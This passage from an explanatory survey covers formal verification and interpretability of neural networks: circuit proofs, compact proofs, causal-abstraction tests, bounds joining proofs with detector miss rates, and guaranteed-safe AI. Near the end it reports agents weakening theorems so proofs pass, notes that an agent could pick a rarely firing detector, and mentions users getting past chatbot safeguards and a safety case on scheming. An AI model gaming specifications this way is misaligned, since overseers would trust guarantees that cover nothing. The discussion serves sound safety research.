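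| Network | Parts | Input region: baseline | Input region: proved | Patched values: zero-patching baseline | Patched values: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 kept; 19.2% hold | 15.8 kept | 20.0 kept; 58.0% hold | 17.0 kept |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 kept; 46.5% hold | 19.2 kept | 65.1 kept; 46.4% hold | 65.6 kept |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 kept; 27.6% hold | 29.6 kept | 32.6 kept; 38.0% hold | 34.3 kept |
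| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 kept; 9.5% hold | 6.8 kept | 5.8 kept; 57.1% hold | 5.4 kept |

The proved circuits all hold by construction, so the interesting result is that they are hardly larger than the baseline circuits. They took between 3 and 90 minutes each, while the baselines took less than a second. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a baseline that also tested slightly altered copies of the images would probably catch many of the failures with little computation. The criterion also matters, since 73% of the baseline digit circuits held when they only had to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin.

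A larger input region can make a proved circuit useless as an explanation, because the circuit may have to keep almost every neuron. When each pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the digit circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

For patching, a small region causes the opposite problem. A circuit can leave out a part that is essential to the output and still pass, because the patch gives that part nearly the value it had before. If Z contains only x, even an empty circuit passes. The digit results fit this explanation, since the proved patching circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. Such a circuit contains the parts whose variation within the region matters, which can be far fewer than the parts the output depends on.

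### Four meanings of "minimal"

Smaller circuits are easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. Its output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. Part v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 copy x1, v4 and v5 are 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and v6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2.

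| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks it | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v1 |

Removing parts one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The minimal neuron patterns of Geng and colleagues have a similar property, so one pass is enough for them. The property fails here because v1 works alone but v1 and v2 together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds when a circuit must meet both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any values that different parts can take separately can also occur together. Real networks are unlikely to meet the last condition exactly,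 because all their parts respond to the same input.

To bound the size of the smallest circuit, they look for groups of parts called blocking sets. If the property above holds, every working circuit contains at least one part from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest selection of parts that does this is a lower bound. On the digit network, some of the circuits they found were exactly that size.

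A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit. In the example, the network appears to simply read x2 if we look at the circuit with v1, and to compute x2 by cancelling x1 if we look at the one with v2 and v4. Both circuits give the correct output, but each leaves out part of what the network does.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations of how a model works internally to prove its accuracy with less computation. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of K numbers from 0 to 63, with K = 4. This task is called Max-of-K. Running a transformer on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K.

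The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. This allows two shortcuts in the proof. Because attention computes a weighted average, a model that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers is also right on mixtures of those sequences. And because numbers well below the largest get little attention, the proof can treat them all like the worst of them.

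| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all small numbers like the worst one | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also bound the attention scores more cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The proved accuracy of 70.2% depends on knowing which quantities barely vary. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of −10y + (10y + z), where y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimizing the two terms separately gives −10, because the two minima occur at different values of y. Someone who knows that the second term depends mostly on y can move its average over z, 10y + 0.5, into the first term. The separate minima are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0, the true minimum. Without this trick, the proved accuracy falls to 34.9%.

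Even a poor explanation can't make such a proof false, which is an advantage over a specification that relies on a probe. The proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation only gives a weak bound.

The main obstacle is the accumulation of small unexplained errors. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern describes this product very well because its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. But if the proof simplifies each matrix separately, it must allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. If four factors can each be 10% too large, their product can be 46% too large, even if the actual errors mostly cancel. For the transformers, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Multiplying out the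 matrices avoids this but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

### From toy tasks to language models

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of how networks with one hidden layer learn to combine two permutations. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting explanations, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. For permutations of five objects, they used their own explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

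People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a useful bound within single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The proof assumes that each layer amplifies the error from the previous layer as much as it can, so if every layer can double an error, the bound on that error grows 1,024-fold over ten layers.

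Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this can work for wide networks with random weights. However, such estimates are not proofs, and these networks are untrained.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of quote mark, in a model the size of GPT-2 small. To obtain the proofs, Somani removed the model's normalization layers, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted the weights that read from those programs. A solver then proved four properties of a circuit with three connections over 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. One is that the circuit picks the right mark, which running the prompts would also show. Another, which no finite number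 of runs could show, is that its choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final activation. For the nearly identical task of closing brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

Somani also found that installing a program doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In a version with about 8,000 parameters, ordinary retraining restored the behaviour through computation that bypassed the program.

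Other guarantees cover narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, over a small region around one input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset of examples for a concept. This protects against a few bad examples, but not against a dataset that misrepresents the concept throughout.

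### Causal roles and concept labels

These proofs establish that certain parts of a network are enough to produce a behaviour, or that the behaviour holds. As with probes, they don't show that a part represents the concept it is labelled with. The compact proofs mostly avoid this problem because "the largest number" has an exact definition, unlike "a harmful request".

Causal abstraction tests a label more directly, by comparing the network with an algorithm whose variables are named concepts. For example, adding the ones digits produces a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the algorithm adds 27 and 64 but uses the carry from the second sum, it outputs 81. Researchers make the same swap in the network by replacing the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry, then check whether the network also outputs 81. To find that part, they usually train an alignment map,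 an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They then swap one of those coordinates.

A probe can pass ordinary tests even when it reads something the model doesn't use, as tracing toxicity probes showed. A swap test is harder to pass because swapping the coordinate's value must change the output in the same way that changing the concept would.

But the result depends on which alignment maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm. On a task of identifying a person in a sentence, their maps passed every swap test on language models with random weights. Researchers therefore usually use only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this choice by noting that nobody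 had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. For example, suppose an activation has three entries: t, the correct tens digit; c, which is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise; and s, which is always 0. Later layers output t + s as the tens digit and ignore c. In the coordinates u = c and v = s − c, we can replace u with its value from another sum while keeping v fixed. For 27 + 64, t is 9, u is 1 and v is −1. Setting u to 0 makes s = u + v equal to −1, so the tens digit becomes 8 and the answer 81. This swap gives the right result for every pair of sums, even though the later layers never use c.

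Similarly, a linear map in Llama-3.1-8B did well on the carry test, but erasing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions, since models can compensate for missing parts. The researchers also found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't determine this in English.

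Whether such results are illusions depends partly on how "illusion" is defined. Makelov and colleagues had earlier objected to swaps that work through directions the model ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may partly lie along such directions. The 2026 paper instead tests whether the two directions that the map combines are causally unrelated in the model. For a real feature, subject-verb agreement in number, the direction that separated the prompts also changed the output, but for the carry, the two directions were perpendicular.

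A causal test can strengthen the case for a concept predicate if the map is simple, erasing the coordinate damages the behaviour, and one direction both separates the inputs and changes the output. But the test covers only the chosen pairs. If rude wording and harm always occur together in those pairs, a coordinate for rudeness could pass as one for harm. A verifier could extend the test to regions by searching for two activations whose swap gives the wrong output. Proving that none exist would establish what the coordinate does throughout those regions, but people would still have to check on labelled inputs whether its value follows harm or rudeness.

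## Joining a proof about activations to measured evidence about a concept

A developer who has proved a rule about a detector can turn it into a claim about the concept by measuring how often the detector is wrong. Cheng and colleagues outlined such a claim for the driving network, using γ for the share of inputs that show a bend the detector misses, but they reported no measurement of γ. A full bound must also allow for activations outside the region the proof covers.

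### One bound from two kinds of evidence

Take one use of the system, drawn at random from deployment, and consider four events:

- C: the concept is present (the road bends right).
- D: the detector fires.
- G: the activation lies in the region that the proof covers.
- B: the output is bad (the network suggests steering far left).

The verifier has proved that no activation in the region both makes the detector fire and leads to a bad output, so B, D and G never occur together. The developer wants to limit P(B and C), the probability that the output is bad and the concept is present.

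Suppose B and C both occur. D and G can't both have occurred as well, so either the detector missed the concept or the activation was outside the region. The probability that at least one of two events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(B and C) ≤ P(C and not D) + P(not G).

This holds even if the two events tend to occur together. The first term is the share of all uses in which the detector misses the concept, and estimating it requires labelled data. The second is the share of all uses in which the activation leaves the region. A program can count these uses without labels, so the developer can estimate the second term from millions of recorded inputs. The proof removes a third term, the probability of a bad output when the detector fires inside the region.

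A runtime monitor does not reduce the first term, and its effect on the second depends on what happens after an alarm. If the monitor only logs a warning, the second term stays. Cheng's laboratory monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of inputs, which would by itself add 0.0062 to the bound. If the system instead discards the network's output and switches to a fallback, only the fallback's bad outputs count, and the term is zero if the fallback is always safe. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a safe fallback is harder to provide for a car. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, and they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

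### How many samples a rare miss needs

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 independent uses from deployment, has people label them, and finds no misses. If the true share of misses is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^3000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.001. So, with 95% confidence, P(C and not D) is at most about 0.001. For n samples without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016.

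If people use the system a million times a day, a bound of 0.001 allows up to about 1,000 uncovered cases a day. The network may behave well in most of them, but the proof gives no information about them. Lowering the bound to one in a million, or one case a day, would take about three million labelled uses without a miss.

For a rare concept, the bound can make a detector look better than it is. If 1% of uses have the concept, the 3,000 samples contain only about 30 positives, and a detector that catches all 30 could still miss almost 10% of positives in general. If one use in 100,000 has the concept, there is a 97% chance that the sample contains no positives, in which case a detector that never fires would get the same bound. Such a detector would also make the proof trivial, because the rule applies only when the detector fires. The combined bound would still be correct, but only because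 the concept is rare.

The developer can get a tighter bound by collecting positives separately. If the detector catches 3,000 out of 3,000 positives, it misses at most about 0.1% of them. If at most 1% of uses have the concept, P(C and not D) is then at most 0.00001, or ten cases a day. However, these positives have to resemble the ones in deployment, and finding 3,000 of them by random sampling would mean labelling about 300,000 uses. Taking them from inputs that the detector has already flagged would require less labelling, but that sample can't be used to estimate the miss rate because it can't contain a miss.

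Errors also add up when a system takes many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the proved property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same calculation applies to misses. With ε = 0.001, up to about 10% of an agent's 100-step tasks could include a miss, a step the proof doesn't cover.

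### Letting the verifier choose the threshold

Lowering the detector's threshold τ reduces misses but gives the verifier more activations to cover. In the worked example at the start, the activation lies in the unit square, the output is y = h1 − h2, and the detector fires when h1 + h2 − 1 is at least τ. The highest output at which the detector fires is 1 − τ, at the point (1, τ), so the rule that y never exceeds 0.6 holds whenever τ is at least 0.4. The engineer who chose 0.5 could have lowered it to 0.4 and caught more bends.

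The rule is false below 0.4, so a better verifier wouldn't help. The photograph in that example with the activation (0.9, 0.2) shows a right bend and has an output of 0.7, which breaks the rule, so no provable threshold can include it.

False alarms do no harm in a rule of this form, so the lowest provable threshold is best. The verifier can find it without labels, which leaves the whole labelled sample for measuring misses at that threshold.

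A second detector can help in the same way. If the proof covers every activation at which either detector fires, the only positives it can leave out are those that both detectors miss. The developer can count these misses directly, without assuming that the two detectors fail independently.

### When the inputs change after the test

The theorem holds for any input as long as the network and the detector stay the same, but the measured term describes only the population the samples came from.

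Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of the same record, and the 95% upper confidence bound is three failures per million miles. They also warn that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them, which could invalidate the estimate. In their view, widespread use of powerful AI will itself create new situations, so developers should assume that the inputs will change.

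Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for misses on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Once someone publishes a wording that the detector misses, many people can copy it, and the miss rate measured on ordinary users is no longer a good estimate of how often the detector will miss. The proof helps by ruling out bad outputs whenever the activation is in the region and the detector fires. An attacker therefore has to evade the detector or leave the region, and a monitor can catch activations that leave the region.

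Training the model against the detector changes the network, so it invalidates the proof as well as the measured evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a proxy for harm to become less reliable once a system optimises against it. After any such change, the developer needs new labels, and finding enough positive examples of a rare concept may take months.

### Which detector error matters where

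The concept's position in the rule determines which detector error is harmful, and therefore which error the developer has to measure. In the table, O stands for a given output, such as the label "truck".

| What the verifier proves on the region | Example | Harmful error | Bound on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the detector fires, the output isn't bad | The road bends right, so the network doesn't steer far left | Miss | P(C and not D) + P(not G) |
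| If the output is O, the detector fires | The label is "truck", so wheels are present | False alarm | P(O and D and not C) + P(not G) |
| If the output is O, the detector is silent | The model answers a request, so the request isn't harmful | Miss | P(O and C and not D) + P(not G) |

The "concept never present" specification is the last row with every output allowed as O.

Negating a concept in the condition reverses which detection error is harmful. One rule in the CLIP study says that something metallic with wheels and without ears must be a truck or a car. The harmful errors are misses for "metallic" and "wheels" but false alarms for "ears", because the proof doesn't cover an image if the detector reports ears that aren't there. A developer who uses the same concept as a condition in one rule and as a conclusion in another should therefore give it a low threshold in the first and a high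 one in the second.

False alarms also take fewer labels to measure. Under the "truck" rule, they can occur only on images where the network outputs "truck" and the detector fires, and a program can pick out those images. If they make up 1% of all images, labeling 3,000 of them without finding a false alarm limits the measured term to about 0.00001. Labeling 3,000 randomly drawn images without finding a miss limits misses only to 0.001, because a miss can occur on any image where the detector does not fire.

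### What the proof adds to an ordinary test

The developer could also use the 3,000 labelled samples to test the rule directly, by counting the right bends on which the network steers far left. The theorem implies that each of these cases is either a miss or an activation outside the region, so the count can't exceed the misses and departures combined. The direct test therefore gives a bound on P(B and C) that is at least as good, and it needs no verifier. The bound on a language model's loss through a sparse autoencoder had the same weakness, since a direct bound on the loss was much tighter.

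The best argument for scepticism about the split guarantee seems to be that the measurement provides nearly all the assurance if the aim is to limit how often violations occur on ordinary inputs.

The proof is more useful when parts of the system change. If the developer retrains only the head, the measured miss rate still applies because the encoder and detector haven't changed, and the developer only has to run the verifier again. A direct test would need a new sample, or at least new outputs for the old one, and developers who keep adjusting the head to pass the same test can no longer trust its result.

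The same applies to new rules about a concept. If the developer tests 100 rules directly, each with 95% confidence, about five of the bounds could be wrong. With a detector, one measurement of how often it misses the concept covers all 100 rules, if the verifier can prove each rule on the same region. Direct testing also does not protect against an attacker.

### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

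Dalrymple and colleagues' programme, guaranteed-safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows, with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They allow learned detectors in specifications. Their scale has eight levels, from no specification to one that captures everything people want. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks represent human concepts.

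They accept that such guarantees depend on assumptions. But they argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. On this view, a detector's miss rate is one more uncertainty to state and include in the calculation.

But Dalrymple and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that detectors for harm are good enough. They say that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable for a system with strong planning abilities. They consider two approaches to the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. One needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts. The other forbids advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful, which requires a reliable way to read its beliefs.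 They call this difficult for black-box models, and the results for deception probes support them.

They see interpretability as useful but not sufficient. It might strengthen statistical bounds by breaking a model into parts, and developers might one day extract an understandable policy from a network and prove that it is safe. They suspect that this is often harder than building a world model. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Many of their designs don't need interpretability, because the verifier checks the system's output against the world model. They also favour stating safety for a whole system, such as a car, even when nobody can specify what its object detector should do. Fewer concepts then need a formal definition, although the assumptions must still account for errors in perception.

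The LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is sceptical of guaranteed-safe AI. It compares the programme with the simulations that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances, but notes that the programme goes far beyond them by adding a formal safety specification, which researchers hope will give very strong guarantees. The comparison also applies to activation specifications, though engineers can measure the strength of steel directly, whereas researchers can check a harm detector only against people's labels.

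Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, has defended formal methods against the objection that the weights of large networks are intractable. He points to existing work on network verification and to AI's growing skill at mathematics. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he cites experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicts that this will make many safety applications possible. He was right about the theorem proving. But these arguments are about how hard it is to find proofs, and a sceptic can accept all of them and still object that the detector may not recognise harm.

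If the sceptics are right about that, interpretability matters more than verification, because it has to supply the evidence that a detector tracks the concept. Getting a guarantee this way is no easier, since some sparse autoencoder features fail to activate when their concept is present, and deception probes that work well in one setting can perform at chance in another.

### Assumptions in a safety case

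A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence. To judge its quality, reviewers look at whether the proof is sound, whether the tools are qualified, whether the verified model matches the real system, and whether they can trace the assumptions. For a rule about activations, the record might look like this:

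| Claim | Evidence | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| The rule holds wherever the detector fires in the region | The verifier's result | The head, detector, threshold or region changes |
| The detector misses the concept in at most 0.1% of uses | 3,000 labelled uses without a miss | The encoder, detector or users change, or someone finds an attack |
| Activations outside the region go to a safe fallback | Tests of the monitor and the fallback | Either one changes, or alarms become more common |
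| The labels match the concept in the rule | Written definition and agreement between labellers | The definition or the labelling process changes |

Separate entries are especially useful when one company builds on another's system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a team of four role-played people at RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that uses a frontier model. They investigated whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, as part of its own safety case. The paper notes that such a company can respond to weaknesses in the supplier's case by adding safeguards to its own product.

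With a rule about activations, RobotCorp could reuse the proof unchanged as long as it kept the same network, detector and region. It would have to measure the miss rate again on a sample it labeled itself, because people give robots different instructions than they give a chatbot. More activations might also fall outside the region.

### What cheaper proofs would change

Proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

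Each specification came from a fuzz harness, a small test program that developers had already written to feed random data to a library. The theorem is that this program does not crash on any input under 64 MB. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the proof covers only one way of using the library. In their example, a library returns a stream in chunks, and its harness reads one chunk and stops. The proof succeeds even though the library checks each request against the stream's total length instead of its remaining length. A program that asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore reads 16 bytes past the end.

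The harness, like the detector in a rule about activations, determines which cases the proof covers, so a valid proof can leave out the case that matters. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that generate every legal sequence of calls, based on the library's code and documentation. They released such harnesses for 29 libraries, although these are harder to prove. A developer can't do the same for "harmful request", because no documentation defines every case.

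Making proofs easier to produce would still help with activations. A developer could use larger regions, which reduces P(not G), and nonlinear detectors that miss fewer positives. They could also routinely prove every rule again after each retraining. AI might also write compact proofs of model accuracy, a subject that Gross and Agrawal, who co-wrote Anthropic's post, have also worked on. But none of this would produce labels or make a rule true at a threshold where it is false.

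Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs are a good use of language models because the proof checker rejects any mistake. People still have to get the theorem itself right. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote most of a 1.6-million-line proof about xv6, an operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The researchers didn't have to inspect the proof, but they designed its overall plan, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They stress that they proved one precise theorem, not that xv6 is free of bugs.

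AI can also write the specification, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In one of their examples, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true and can be proved. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

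An agent that chooses the detector could do the same thing by picking one that rarely fires. This would show up in the combined bound as a high miss rate, but only if the labelled sample contains enough positives.
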